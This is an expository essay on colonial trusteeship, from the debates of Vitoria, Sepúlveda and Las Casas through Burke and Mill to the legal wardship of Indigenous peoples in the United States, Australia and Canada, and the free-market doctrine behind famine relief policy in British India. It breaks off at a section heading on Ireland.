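# Colonial trusteeship: ruling other peoples on the claim of superior knowledge

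## The argument for ruling people for their own good

Colonial trusteeship is the doctrine that one people may govern another as a guardian manages a child's affairs, for the child's benefit and only until the child can manage alone. Spanish theologians argued over an early form of it in the sixteenth century. British politicians began calling it a trust in the 1780s, and empires used it to defend their rule in Asia, Africa and the Pacific until the decolonization of the 1960s. The powers that met at Berlin in 1884–85 to settle terms for trade and occupation in Africa pledged to look after the welfare of its peoples, and Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant (1919) referred to a "sacred trust of civilization". William Bain's *The idea of trusteeship in international society* traces the idea from the East India Company to the failed states of recent times and finds that, throughout,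 those considered fit to rule govern people deemed incapable, in those people's interest, and teach them as they govern.

The argument in full has four premises.

1. The governed cannot govern themselves, or not without serious harm to themselves.
2. The ruler knows better than they do what is good for them and how to bring it about.
3. The ruler uses its power for their benefit.
4. The rule ends when they are ready to govern themselves.

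The first two claims alone justify very little, since a ruler who knows more than the governed can use that knowledge to rob them. The moral case therefore depends mostly on the third and fourth, which are promises the ruler makes about its own conduct. The argument does not require consent, because if a people really cannot judge its own interests, its refusal counts for no more than a child's refusal of medicine. This is paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good, applied to whole peoples.

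### Vitoria and the debate at Valladolid

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who taught theology at Salamanca, examined the legality of the Spanish conquests in a public lecture that *Defending Empire* dates to January 1539. In the lecture, titled *The First Relectio* in an older English translation, he first asks whether the peoples of the Americas truly owned their goods and had true princes before the Spaniards came. He concludes that they did, since neither sin nor unbelief had taken away their property and they were of sound mind.

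Vitoria then goes through the grounds on which Spain might lawfully have come to rule them. He accepts seven, at least as possibilities, including the rescue of innocent people from human sacrifice, an ally's call for help, and a free choice by the majority to take the Spanish king as sovereign. He neither affirms nor entirely condemns the eighth and last. According to the reports he has, these peoples lack proper laws and magistrates, letters and careful farming, so perhaps the crown might appoint governors over them in their own interest. In support, he reasons that if all the adults died and only boys and youths survived, the crown could surely take charge of them while they remained children, and that the same should hold for the parents if they are as dull as people say.

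Vitoria's passage already contains all four premises, the last of them in the phrase about how long the children's condition lasts. It also sets a limit. The arrangement must serve the Indians and "not merely" the profit of the Spaniards, and Vitoria adds that all the danger to the soul lies on this point. But he lacks evidence. He had never crossed the Atlantic, and he says openly that he is relying on those who had been among the Indians. In his opening pages, he had found the same people to be of sound mind. Davis (2023), in *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*, reads him as refusing to call Indians incapable of reason while still borrowing the idea of guardianship to justify war against injustice, which fits the text's wavering. Vitoria also imagines an objector who warns that if none of the titles held, Spain would lose its trade and the treasury would suffer. He replies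 that the Portuguese trade with similar peoples at great profit without subjecting them.

Eleven years later, Charles V called theologians and jurists to Valladolid (1550–51) to consider whether Spain could lawfully make war on the Indians to convert them. The humanist scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had none of Vitoria's hesitation, took from Aristotle the idea that some people are slaves by nature and live better under a master. He argued that conquest would benefit the Indians by stopping human sacrifice and opening the way to salvation, and that if they resisted such beneficial rule, they gave their superiors a just cause for war.

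Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican and former bishop of Chiapas who had spent decades in the Americas, denied nearly all of this. He argued that the Indians had their own cities, rulers and laws, which contradicted the premise that they were incapable of governing themselves. He also argued that wars to rescue the victims of sacrifice killed far more innocents than the sacrifices did, and that persuasion was the only proper way to spread the faith. *‘Poisons Disguised with Honey’* (2013) traces the history of the civilizing mission (an empire's claim to rule in order to raise the governed to a higher level of civilization) from Valladolid to the nineteenth century. Its title comes from Las Casas, who used honey as an image for the talk of the Indians' good.

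The judges at Valladolid never issued a joint verdict. Las Casas had reason for suspicion whoever was right about Indian society, because many of the witnesses to Indian incapacity were living off Indian land and labour. The crown also could not easily enforce the benevolence that Vitoria had required. In an online selection from *De Indis*, the same lecture under its Latin name, the editors point to distance, slow communication and the crown's own need for colonial wealth.

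### Burke's trust, and what a trust ordinarily requires

Vitoria treated guardianship as one doubtful title to rule among several, but Edmund Burke made something like it the condition of all political power. *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783* addressed a bill by Charles James Fox to transfer the government of British India from the directors of the East India Company, a trading corporation that had conquered Bengal, to commissioners named by Parliament. Burke argued that nobody holds power over others by nature. All such power takes something from the natural equality of mankind, so its holders must ultimately use it for the benefit of those they rule. He concluded that such power is a trust and that its holders must account for how they use it.

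Burke thought that India had laws and an old civilization and that the Company had failed it, and he did not rest his argument on Indian incapacity. In a passage that circulates separately as the *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*, he complained that young men, "boys almost", governed there without sympathy for the people and dealt with them only as far as making a sudden fortune required. But he wanted the Company to answer to Parliament, from which it held its charter, and not to the Indians who were meant to benefit. The Lords rejected the bill within weeks. Burke later led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general, whose trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal.

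Colonial trusteeship can be compared with an ordinary private trust, in which one person, the trustee, holds property for another, the beneficiary, who is often a child. English law assumes that trustees will be tempted, so a trustee may not buy the trust's property or borrow its money, however fair the terms, unless the trust deed, a court or the beneficiaries permit it. Lawyers call this the ban on self-dealing. The trustee must also keep accounts and produce them. A beneficiary who suspects a breach can sue (a child does so through an adult), and the court can make the trustee repay the loss or put someone else in charge. Davis traces guardianship back to Roman law, which had one form for children without a male head of household and another for adults deemed unable to manage their affairs. Davis gives the core modern duties as loyalty and care.

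| | Private trust | Colonial trusteeship, as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the giver of the property, or a court | By the ruler itself, through conquest, treaty or a bargain with other empires |
| Profit | No self-dealing without permission | The ruling state, its companies and its settlers could profit openly |
| Account | To the beneficiary | To the ruler's own crown or parliament |
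| Complaint | A lawsuit before an independent court | A petition to the ruler |
| End | A fixed date or event, or the demand of adult beneficiaries who together own the whole interest | The ruler's judgement that the people were ready |

One exception was New Spain's court for Indigenous litigants, the Juzgado General de los Indios, which Davis notes that peoples such as the Nahuas sometimes used successfully to protect their land. The forms of private law did not guarantee protection by themselves. In Oklahoma in the early 1920s, county judges appointed guardians for Native landowners under ordinary probate law, and investigators found guardians, bankers and attorneys enriching themselves from the estates. Davis cites cases like this to argue that fiduciary law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, can make exploitation easier.

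Some defenders of empire openly abandoned the private trustee model's restrictions on self-dealing. Frederick Lugard, a former governor-general of Nigeria, wrote in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922) that Europe was in Africa for the "mutual benefit" of its own industrial classes and of the "native races" in their progress to a "higher plane", and that a civilized administration aimed to serve both. A solicitor who offered to manage a child's estate for his own benefit as well as the child's would need someone's permission. Lugard could fairly say that both sides may gain from trade, but his argument runs into difficulty where their interests conflict, such as over wages or land ownership, because one of the two parties also makes the decision.

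### Mill's conditions for legitimate despotism

John Stuart Mill stated the argument most carefully, and he knew colonial administration from his own work. He joined the East India Company's London office in 1823, at seventeen, and drafted its dispatches to India for much of his working life, though he never went there. He left in 1858, when Parliament took the government of India away from the Company.

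In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, but he exempts children and "backward states of society" from this rule. *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (Chiu and Taylor, 2011) pieces together the conditions under which he considers despotism over such a people legitimate. The people must not yet be able to improve through free and equal discussion, and the ruler must both aim at their improvement and achieve it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill adds that foreign rule is as legitimate as any other if it is the form of government that "most facilitates" the people's passage to a higher stage. He calls rulers who do not even attempt this "selfish usurpers".

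A legitimate despot therefore works towards his own removal. His right to rule rests on the people's inability to learn by persuasion, so he loses it once he has taught them. If he fails to teach them, he does not meet Mill's condition that he succeed. Chiu and Taylor reconstruct the stages of this teaching from several of Mill's books. A people in what Mill considers the lowest state first learns obedience and steady work, and he thinks even slavery might be defensible for this purpose at that stage. The ruler then replaces personal command with general rules, which leave people room to decide things for themselves. Mill is vague about how this happens, so Chiu and Taylor suggest the peasant proprietor of his *Principles of Political Economy*, who pays a fixed rent, keeps the surplus and so learns to plan and save. Later the people acquire a national outlook and a readiness to resist local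 tyrants, and send representatives to advise the ruler. Finally, their advice becomes binding.

Mill partly explains why a native despot would share power with his subjects. A king who needs help against his barons may give his subjects a voice that his heirs cannot take back. Chiu and Taylor see no such pressure on a foreign power, which also lacks the language and religion that a native king shares with his subjects. They conclude that Mill relies on the rulers' sense of duty.

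Mill's practical remedy was to give control of India to the people least tempted to misuse it. He thought the obvious arrangement, a minister for India who answers to Parliament, was about the worst available. Responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, he writes, but responsibility to somebody else "is as likely to produce evil as good". English voters, he argues, know next to nothing about India. When they interfere, they press for Bible teaching in government schools, which Hindu parents would take for a plot to convert their children, or they side with the English settlers, who have friends and newspapers at home and treat any protection of Indians as an injury to themselves. Even philanthropy can help the wrong people, because deposed tyrants and great landlords can find advocates in London and the poor cannot. Mill did see one merit in Parliament's oversight,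 which was that it forced public discussion of the government's acts, where one or two well-informed critics might do some good.

Mill wanted instead a permanent specialist body on the Company's model, with the ministry of the day keeping only a right of inspection and a veto. Its officials would go out young, start at the bottom and rise on proven ability. He argues that such a body has no duty except to the governed, and that the Company, under its last constitution, could hardly profit from misgovernment. He was partly right, since Parliament had ended the Company's trade in 1833. But its stockholders still drew a guaranteed dividend from Indian taxes, and its officials had salaries and careers to protect. Chiu and Taylor add that competitive examinations select for intelligence, and that Mill seems to hope, without saying why, that they will also select for virtue. They also compare his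 argument with *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he calls men in general unfit for power over dependants. Husbands often have some affection for their wives, so if Mill distrusted them, he had more reason to distrust a district officer in Bengal.

Mill's own writing also casts doubt on the premise that the rulers have superior knowledge. Mill writes that foreigners "do not feel with the people", depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and tend to trust the servile. In the *Principles*, he describes how this led British administrators in Bengal to mistake the zemindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for a landed gentry and make them owners of the soil. This left the peasants under landlords who improved nothing. Mill blamed the mistake on the inability of ordinary minds to imagine a society unlike their own.

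Mill counts security among the advantages of foreign rule, because irresistible force protects it from the coups that cut short the work of a good native despot. Yet in a passage that Chiu and Taylor quote from his essay on non-intervention, he says Indian princes under British protection became so oppressive because British arms had freed them from the fear of rebellion and conquest, the only checks they had. He does not seem to have noticed this further problem, and he gives no reason why the same security should make English rulers better.

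### Who certifies that a people is incapable, or ready

None of these writers provides an outside judge to decide whether a people needs a guardian, or a date when the guardianship ends. When a court considers a guardian for an adult, it hears evidence that the person concerned can contest, and a child's guardianship ends on a set birthday. Vitoria relied on the reports of Spaniards. Mill relied on a scale of civilization that the ruling nation drew up and applied itself, and he states no readiness standard (a condition a people must meet before the ruler grants self-government) that the governed could show they had met.

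The closest Mill comes to a test of readiness for self-government is the capacity to improve through free and equal discussion, which people have few chances to show under a despotism. The virtues on Chiu and Taylor's list are no easier for an outsider to judge. Obedience comes at the beginning and resistance to tyranny near the end, so a ruler can see the same revolt as a relapse or a sign of maturity. In his own chapter, for example, Mill credits a rebellion in Canada with teaching England to stop meddling there, and reports with approval that colonies "of European race" now enjoy full internal self-government. India had its own great rebellion in 1857, four years before the book came out, but Mill draws no such lesson from it and places India still "at a great distance" from representative government.

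Colonial rulers could test whether a people is ready to govern itself. They could let a province govern itself for ten years under published terms, or let an outside body examine the people against conditions fixed in advance. The advisory assemblies in Mill's later stages would at least leave a record of how representatives had argued and decided. Without such evidence, no facts could disprove the claim that a people is not ready, and the rulers who judge that claim would lose power by finding it false.

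### Whether Mill's liberalism needs an empire

Chiu and Taylor summarize the scholarly debate since the 1990s over what this implies about Mill's liberalism. Uday Mehta (1999) comes closest to holding that Mill's liberalism requires empire. He reads Mill as putting progress above consent and basing each person's rights on the supposed history of their whole people. Jennifer Pitts (2005) objects that Mill never asks whether colonial rule is inherently prone to abuse and offers only a rough contrast between barbarians and the civilized. Margaret Kohn and Daniel O'Neill (2006) find him more ambivalent, citing his campaign to prosecute Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, for abuses in suppressing an uprising there in 1865.

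A passage in *On Liberty* supports the view that Mill's principles plainly conflict with empire. Mill disliked the Mormons' polygamy, but he says he is not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilized. Chiu and Taylor think the inconsistency is only apparent, because Mill believed that persuasion could reach Mormons but not yet "barbarians". They defend his theory as coherent and reject the picture of him as an uncritical imperialist. However, they doubt that a democracy would ever limit its own power in the way he recommends, and Parliament had already declined to do so in 1858.

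"Permits" is probably the right verb, because Mill's principle does not oblige a free people to acquire subjects but would allow a strictly limited despotism over a subject people if his factual claims about them were true. Their reply to Mehta and Pitts succeeds to that extent. But it does very little to justify actual empires, because Mill demands a ruler who understands the governed and has no stake in keeping them down. In his own writing on India, he explains why foreigners seldom meet the first requirement and why a nation with settlers and voters at home will struggle to meet the second.

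## Indigenous peoples as legal wards in the United States, Australia and Canada

Mill feared that settlers with friends and newspapers at home would corrupt the government of a subject people. In the United States, Australia and Canada, the settlers were the voters, and many of them wanted the land of the people their governments had promised to protect. Governments in all three countries came to treat Indigenous people as wards, whose affairs a guardian legally manages. At the height of this system, officials could decide where a person lived, whom she married, what happened to her wages and who raised her children.

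### How American courts turned protection into power

In the late 1820s Georgia set out to take lands that federal treaties guaranteed to the Cherokee Nation. Its legislature annulled Cherokee law, stopped Cherokees from testifying against most white people, seized the gold mines and arranged to hand out the land to Georgians by lottery. The Cherokees, who by then had a written constitution, courts and schools, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to intervene. In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that most of the judges accepted the Cherokees as a political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". But the Court refused to hear the case, because only a foreign state could bring this kind of suit and Marshall thought the tribes were "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to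 his guardian".

The American ward doctrine therefore started with a people whom the judges had just found able to govern themselves. Marshall was describing a weaker nation's reliance on a stronger one for protection, and he did not conclude that Congress could run the Cherokees' internal affairs. The Cherokees did not get that protection. The president had already told them that he had no power to shield them from Georgia's laws. In 1832, the Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that those laws had no force in Cherokee country, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 federal troops began driving the Cherokees west, and thousands died.

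Half a century later, in *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court drew a conclusion that Marshall had not, that the tribes' dependence gave Congress power over them. Congress had made murder and other serious crimes between Indians on reservations a federal matter, and prosecutors had charged a man named Kagama with killing another Indian on the Hoopa Valley reservation in California. Justice Samuel Miller could find no clause in the Constitution that gave Congress this authority, so he relied on the tribes' condition. He wrote that they were "the wards of the nation", dependent on it for food and political rights, and that the people of the surrounding states were often their "deadliest enemies". From their weakness, he wrote, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power".

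Miller also conceded that this weakness was largely due to the federal government's own dealings with them. By his reasoning, a government gains authority over a people by impoverishing it. The hostile settlers he described had little to do with the case, since both the accused and the victim were Indians.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) took the doctrine furthest. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowas and Comanches, whose reservation the Apaches shared, made any cession of common land invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to divide part of the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest, about 2,150,000 acres, for $2 million, or about 93 cents an acre. The government's agent on the reservation certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough. The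 agreement also gave that agent a share of the land, as one of several named "friends of the Indians". When the Senate asked for a check, the Secretary of the Interior counted 639 men aged 21 or over on a payment roll, which left the agreement 23 signatures short.

A tribal council protested in 1899 that the interpreters had misrepresented the terms, and that a reservation with about thirty acres of farmland per person could not support farmers. It asked to keep the reservation, or at least to have enough land to raise cattle. Congress improved the agreement by striking out the agent's share and setting aside 480,000 acres for common grazing. But it never sent the changes back to the tribes for their signatures, and it passed them inside a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

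Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. Justice Edward White wrote that the Court did not need to consider the alleged fraud or the missing signatures, because Congress could override an Indian treaty and judges had to presume its "perfect good faith". He called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment" of the wards' property and said that if it had injured them, they could appeal to Congress. A private guardian who sold a child's land on disputed signatures would have had to defend the sale before a judge. The Court partly retreated in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), when it refused to presume good faith in the taking of the Black Hills and upheld an award of more than $100 million, which the Sioux have left untouched because they want the land.

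### Allotment, 1887–1934

The division of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation followed the policy of allotment, which Congress had made general in the Dawes Act. Supporters of allotment wanted wardship to end. According to the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, they reasoned that Indians who owned farms would gradually join white society, and that the government could then stop treating them as dependants. Congress also set a date for wardship to end, which Mill had not done.

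First the president chose a reservation, and surveyors divided it. Each head of a family received 160 acres, each single adult or orphan 80, and every other child 40. These amounts doubled where the land was fit only for grazing. If someone refused to choose a plot, an official could choose one for him after four years. The government then held the plot in trust for twenty-five years, during which the owner could not sell it. After that, he was to receive a fee patent, an ordinary deed free of the trust, unless the president extended the trust.

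The government could negotiate with the tribe to buy the land left over, but had to pass any farmland it bought on to settlers. The Treasury held the payment for the tribe at three per cent interest, and Congress decided when to spend it on the tribe's "education and civilization". Congress also arranged to recover the first $100,000 of surveying costs from the land sales. The Act required the tribe's consent to a sale, but after *Lone Wolf* Congress could remove that requirement.

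In 1906 Congress passed the Burke Act, which let officials end the trust early. *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (1981) describes the procedure. An owner applied to the local superintendent, who waited thirty days and then sent the application to Washington with a report on the owner's competence to manage his own affairs. If the Secretary of the Interior was satisfied, the owner received his deed. He could then sell or mortgage the land, and the county could tax it, and sell it if he did not pay.

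Officials then began to declare people competent even if they had not applied. Commissions toured the reservations looking for such people, and in 1917 the commissioner of Indian affairs, Cato Sells, announced that he would release most able-bodied adults who had less than half Indian ancestry. According to McMillen (2025), officials issued more than 32,000 fee patents covering 4.2 million acres between 1906 and 1920, and forced about 10,000 of these patents on their recipients. Neda Laura Parker, a Comanche woman quoted in the University of Virginia's *Land Sales*, protested in 1925: "I never asked for a patent fee. I never wanted a patent fee." Sells admitted in 1920 that a large share of the recipients soon disposed of their land, often for too little, and that many ended up homeless.

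On the White Earth reservation in Minnesota, ancestry also became a test of competence. Congress lifted the restrictions on land sales by adults of mixed ancestry in 1906, and speculators moved in. *Clouded Land Titles* records that Congress ordered a roll in 1913 stating whether each owner was of full or mixed blood. Anthropologists had to help settle disputes over ancestry, and they examined people's hair and scratched their skin to see how it reddened.

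Allotment also gave officials an incentive to declare people competent too soon, because the finding allowed their land to be sold and made them county taxpayers. Officials could misuse the standard by never declaring someone ready or by declaring people ready who would predictably be ruined, and those affected had no effective way to contest either decision.

Indian land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the usual totals, which appear in FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* gives 136.4 million and 49.4 million. Their series leaves out allotted land in many years, so the comparison is rough, but either pair of figures means a loss of almost two-thirds. Their yearly figures show that some 52 million acres had gone by 1900, before the Burke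 Act and before any of the twenty-five-year trusts under the Dawes Act could expire, so careless or cheated individual owners cannot explain a loss on that scale. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* attributes the loss of 60 million acres to outright cessions and sales of "surplus" land to the government, which was also the trustee.

Families who kept their allotments had another problem, because heirs inherited the land in undivided shares. Each heir owned a share of the whole allotment rather than a particular field. Suppose a 160-acre allotment brings in $1,600 a year in rent, and every owner leaves four children who inherit equally.

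| Generation | Owners | Each owner's share | Equivalent in acres | Yearly rent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner | 1 | 1 | 160 | $1,600 |
| Children | 4 | 1/4 | 40 | $400 |
| Grandchildren | 16 | 1/16 | 10 | $100 |
| Great-grandchildren | 64 | 1/64 | 2.5 | $25 |
| Next generation | 256 | 1/256 | 0.625 | $6.25 |

An heir who wanted to farm the land had to persuade the other owners, so the agency usually leased it to an outsider. Real cases were worse than this example. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a forty-acre tract in Dakota country that earned $1,080 a year for 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents each. Managing it cost the government an estimated $17,560 a year. The U.S. Congress had offered one way out in its 1908 law on inherited allotments, when it required the Secretary of the Interior to identify the heirs and allowed a sale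 if he found them incapable of managing their own affairs.

Congress stopped allotment in 1934 and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. This halted the worst of the land losses but left the divided shares in place.

### Osage oil, the Cobell accounts and Navajo water

The Osages of Oklahoma kept the oil and gas under their reservation in common when Congress divided the surface land. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll held a headright, an equal share of the mineral income, and by the early 1920s the oil boom had made many of them rich. Congress responded in 1921 by limiting adults without a certificate of competency to $1,000 a quarter of their own money. County courts put local white businessmen and lawyers in charge of many Osage estates. David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) reports a government estimate that guardians stole at least $8 million from Osage wards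 before 1925.

Because outsiders could inherit headrights, some people stood to profit from the deaths of their Osage neighbours. William Hale, a cattleman who called himself a friend of the tribe, arranged the murders of several relatives of his nephew's Osage wife so that their wealth would pass to her household. The killings had gone on for four years before Congress, in 1925, barred people of no Osage descent from inheriting headrights from anyone of half or more Osage ancestry.

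The federal government managed the money from most allotted land, collecting rent, royalties and timber payments and crediting them to individual accounts. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in 1996 on behalf of about 300,000 account holders. She first asked for a proper accounting of their money, which the Interior Department could not produce. Judge Royce Lamberth held two cabinet secretaries in contempt in 1999 for failing to hand over records, and ruled later that year that the government had breached its trust. An appeals court removed him from the case in 2006 because his attacks on the department made him appear biased.

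His successor, James Robertson, concluded in 2008 that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend, and put the sum due at about $456 million, whereas the plaintiffs had asked for $47 billion. The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, of which $1.9 billion went to a fund for buying divided shares of land and returning the land to tribes. Nobody knows how close the settlement came to what the government owed. Ordinary trust law resolves doubts caused by poor records against the trustee, but in this case much of the burden fell on the beneficiaries.

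The Navajo Nation's claim was less definite than Cobell's, which rested on a statute requiring an accounting and on identifiable money in named accounts. An 1868 treaty gave the Navajos a reservation and, by implication, a right to the water it needed. The tribe wanted the government to assess how much water that was and plan how to supply it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in *Arizona et al. v. Navajo Nation et al* (2023). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the United States is "a sovereign, not a private trustee", and owes a tribe only the enforceable duties it has expressly accepted in a treaty, statute or regulation. The treaty promised schools, seeds and a blacksmith's shop, but no help in securing water.

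Kavanaugh had a serious argument for leaving the decision to elected officials. Western water is scarce, so water for the Navajos may mean less for others, and elected officials had already authorized billions of dollars for pipes and wells on the reservation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, thought the majority had rejected a demand the Navajos had not made. He wrote that the government holds some of their water rights in trust, and that they were asking it to identify those rights. A trustee managing a child's property could hardly refuse such a request.

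In *Kagama* (1886), the Court inferred a broad power over the tribes from a duty to protect them that no constitutional clause stated, yet in 2023 it would not enforce a duty unless the government had put it in writing. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, found it at least slightly incongruous to use the Indians' trust in the government as a basis for a power that can restrict their rights. He also doubted that any general trust relationship had a constitutional foundation. If he is right, the plenary power loses one of its main supports too.

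### Australia's protectors

Australian colonies and states gave officials called protectors control over Aboriginal people. Queensland's 1897 law let protectors send Aboriginal people to reserves and keep them there, and required employers to get permits to hire them. A later amendment required Aboriginal women to get a protector's permission to marry non-Aboriginal men. Western Australia's Aborigines Act of 1905 made the Chief Protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child up to age sixteen, including those whose parents were caring for them.

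The protectors also handled money. In Queensland, employers paid much of an Aboriginal worker's wage to the local protector, usually a policeman, who banked it and decided whether the worker could withdraw any. Officials took levies from the accounts, the state used the pooled savings for its own purposes, and some protectors stole. Most workers could not have checked their balance, and they would often have had to complain to the same man who held their money. The historian Rosalind Kidd argues in *Trustees on Trial* (2006) that governments which took charge of people's earnings should be accountable for them as trustees.

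From 1944, Aboriginal people in Western Australia could apply to leave wardship through a certificate of citizenship. Applicants had to have adopted "civilised" habits and avoided Aboriginal company, apart from close family, for two years. Officials could later cancel the certificate. The requirements tested applicants' separation from other Aboriginal people at least as much as their ability to manage their own lives.

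In 1997, Australia's human rights commission published *Bringing Them Home*, the report of its national inquiry into the removal of Indigenous children, which took evidence from 535 Indigenous people. The report estimated that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children were taken from their families between about 1910 and 1970, and argued that the policy of absorbing them into the white population met the legal definition of genocide. Both claims drew criticism. Robert Manne, who defends the inquiry's central findings, thinks one in ten is closer to the truth, and Keith Windschuttle argues that officials mostly removed children who were neglected or orphaned. Some certainly were, but from 1915 the Aborigines Protection Board in New South Wales could take a child without first proving neglect to a magistrate, which officials still had to do for white children. The government would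 not have needed to abolish the hearing for Aboriginal children if it had believed they were neglected.

Survivors had difficulty in court. In *Kruger v. Commonwealth* (1997), the High Court upheld the Northern Territory's old removal law, and several judges reasoned that the law could not have authorized genocide because it required officials to use their powers for the benefit of Aboriginal people. The law's stated purpose helped protect it from challenge, much as the presumption of good faith had protected Congress. But ten years later Bruce Trevorrow won damages from South Australia, whose officials had taken him as a baby without legal authority and hidden this from his mother.

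Prime Minister Kevin Rudd apologized to the Stolen Generations in 2008. Australian governments have mostly paid compensation through settlements. Queensland settled a class action over withheld wages for A$190 million in 2019, Western Australia agreed to pay up to A$180.4 million in 2023, and the federal government offered up to A$202 million in 2024 for workers in the Northern Territory. In 2025 Western Australia, one of the last states without a compensation scheme for children removed from their families, promised A$85,000 to each living survivor. Victoria's Yoorrook Justice Commission reported that year that colonization there had amounted to genocide, although three of its five commissioners did not endorse the key findings. The state parliament apologized to First Peoples that December.

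### Canada's Indian Act and the residential schools

Canada had the most explicit readiness standard of the three countries, but almost nobody wanted to meet it. Under a law of 1857, an Indian man could become a full citizen, or "enfranchised", if examiners found him literate in English or French, free of debt and of good moral character. Many white voters of the time could not have met these conditions. An enfranchised man gave up his legal status as an Indian and received a piece of the reserve as his own. Only one man is known to have completed the process before Parliament incorporated it into the Indian Act in 1876.

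Candidates for enfranchisement lost their treaty rights and their place in the community, so the low numbers are weak evidence about their capacity. Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge of Indian affairs, took the numbers as a reason to make enfranchisement compulsory. In 1920 he obtained a law that let the government enfranchise men without their consent, and told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to continue until every Indian in Canada had been absorbed. Parliament repealed the measure two years later and brought back a version of it in 1933. From 1927 to 1951 it was an offence to raise money for a tribe's legal claim without the Indian affairs department's permission, so the department could decide whether its wards could hire a lawyer against it. In August 2025 the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled in *Nicholas v. Canada* that the Indian Act still discriminates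 against descendants of enfranchised people.

Canada paid churches to run residential schools, and from 1920 officials could compel attendance. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which reported in 2015 after hearing more than 6,000 witnesses, estimated that at least 150,000 children attended the schools, and called the policy cultural genocide. It had confirmed about 3,200 deaths. The records omitted the child's name in about a third of these cases and the cause of death in about half. In the early 1940s, pupils died at almost five times the rate of Canadian children in general.

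The government had known of the danger for decades. Peter Bryce, its chief medical officer for Indian affairs, reported in 1907 that about a quarter of the pupils covered by a survey of western schools had died, mostly of tuberculosis. He recommended reforms that Scott judged too expensive. These figures come from school and government records, not from the later radar surveys of possible graves, most of which remain unexcavated. Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologized in 2008. Kimberly Murray, the government's appointed adviser on missing children and burial sites, concluded in October 2024 that the children who never came home were victims of enforced disappearance.

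The United States ran similar boarding schools. An Interior Department investigation reported in July 2024 that the government had operated or supported 417 of them, and confirmed that at least 973 children had died there. President Joe Biden apologized that October. In May 2025 the Wichita and Affiliated Tribes and the Washoe Tribe sued the government, alleging that it had paid for the schools partly out of the tribes' own trust funds and seeking an account of the money. The allegation is at least plausible, because the Dawes Act expressly allowed Congress to spend the proceeds of tribal land on "education and civilization".

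### Did wardship protect people from settlers?

Officials in all three countries defended wardship as protection from settlers, and the danger was real. Georgia's legislature had taken gold-bearing land from the Cherokee. In Queensland, settlers and native police had killed Aboriginal people in large numbers, and employers kidnapped workers or paid them in opium ash. The best evidence for the officials' defence comes from fee patents, which removed the trust restrictions on Native American land. While land was in trust, speculators could not buy it and counties could not seize it for taxes. After officials issued fee patents, many owners lost their land.

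The defence that wardship protected Indigenous people from settlers holds up well for restrictions on outsiders, such as bans on buying Indian land and laws against kidnapping workers. It is a weaker defence of control over the wards themselves. Withholding an Aboriginal stockman's wages or taking his daughter away to a school did not make settlers less dangerous. In the United States, the largest transfers of Indian land to settlers also went through the government, which was supposed to keep settlers out.

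In 1954 Congress decided that the Menominee tribe of Wisconsin, which ran a successful sawmill, was ready to do without federal supervision, and in 1961 it ended the federal trust over the tribe's land. The tribe then had to pay taxes on its forest, could not afford to keep its hospital open and began selling lakeside lots to outsiders. Menominee campaigners led by Ada Deer asked for the trust back, and Congress restored it in 1973. They wanted federal protection for their land, but with an elected Menominee government managing it.

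## Famine relief and free-market doctrine in Ireland and British India

American, Australian and Canadian officials harmed their wards mostly by taking their land, wages and children. The gravest charge against officials in Ireland and British India is that they withheld food and money from starving people because they believed private trade would feed them better than the government could. Famine is a hard test of their claim to know best, because they applied this theory repeatedly and left records of the results.

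### Why officials trusted merchants

Free-market doctrine held that when a harvest failed, higher grain prices made the supply last longer, because people ate less, and attracted grain from places where it was cheap. A government that forced the price down would therefore make the grain run out too soon, and one that traded grain itself would scare off merchants, who could not compete with the Treasury. Officials also argued on moral grounds that generous relief would attract people who could manage without it, and that they would learn to depend on the state.

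Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that drought in rice-growing countries would hardly ever cause a famine if governments allowed free trade. Mill, whose *Principles* many officials had studied, accepted state purchases where private merchants were unlikely to act, but otherwise thought them a great error. Dreze's *Famine Prevention in India* (1988) cites research showing that almost every document on Indian famine policy over a century refers to Smith, Mill or both. The historian B. M. Bhatia suspected that officials used the theory to hide their fear of having to pay to feed millions. Dreze doubts that they could have kept up such a pretence for a hundred years. Officials may have both believed the theory and wanted to save money, since following it usually cost the government less.

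But high prices only attract grain to people who can pay them. Suppose a labourer's daily wage buys four pounds of rice. If the price triples, the same wage buys a pound and a third. If a drought also leaves him with work only one day in three, he can afford less than half a pound a day, and merchants have no reason to bring rice to his village. Richard Baird Smith, who reported on a famine in northern India in 1860–61, saw this and called Indian famines "rather famines of work than of food".

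### Ireland, 1845–52

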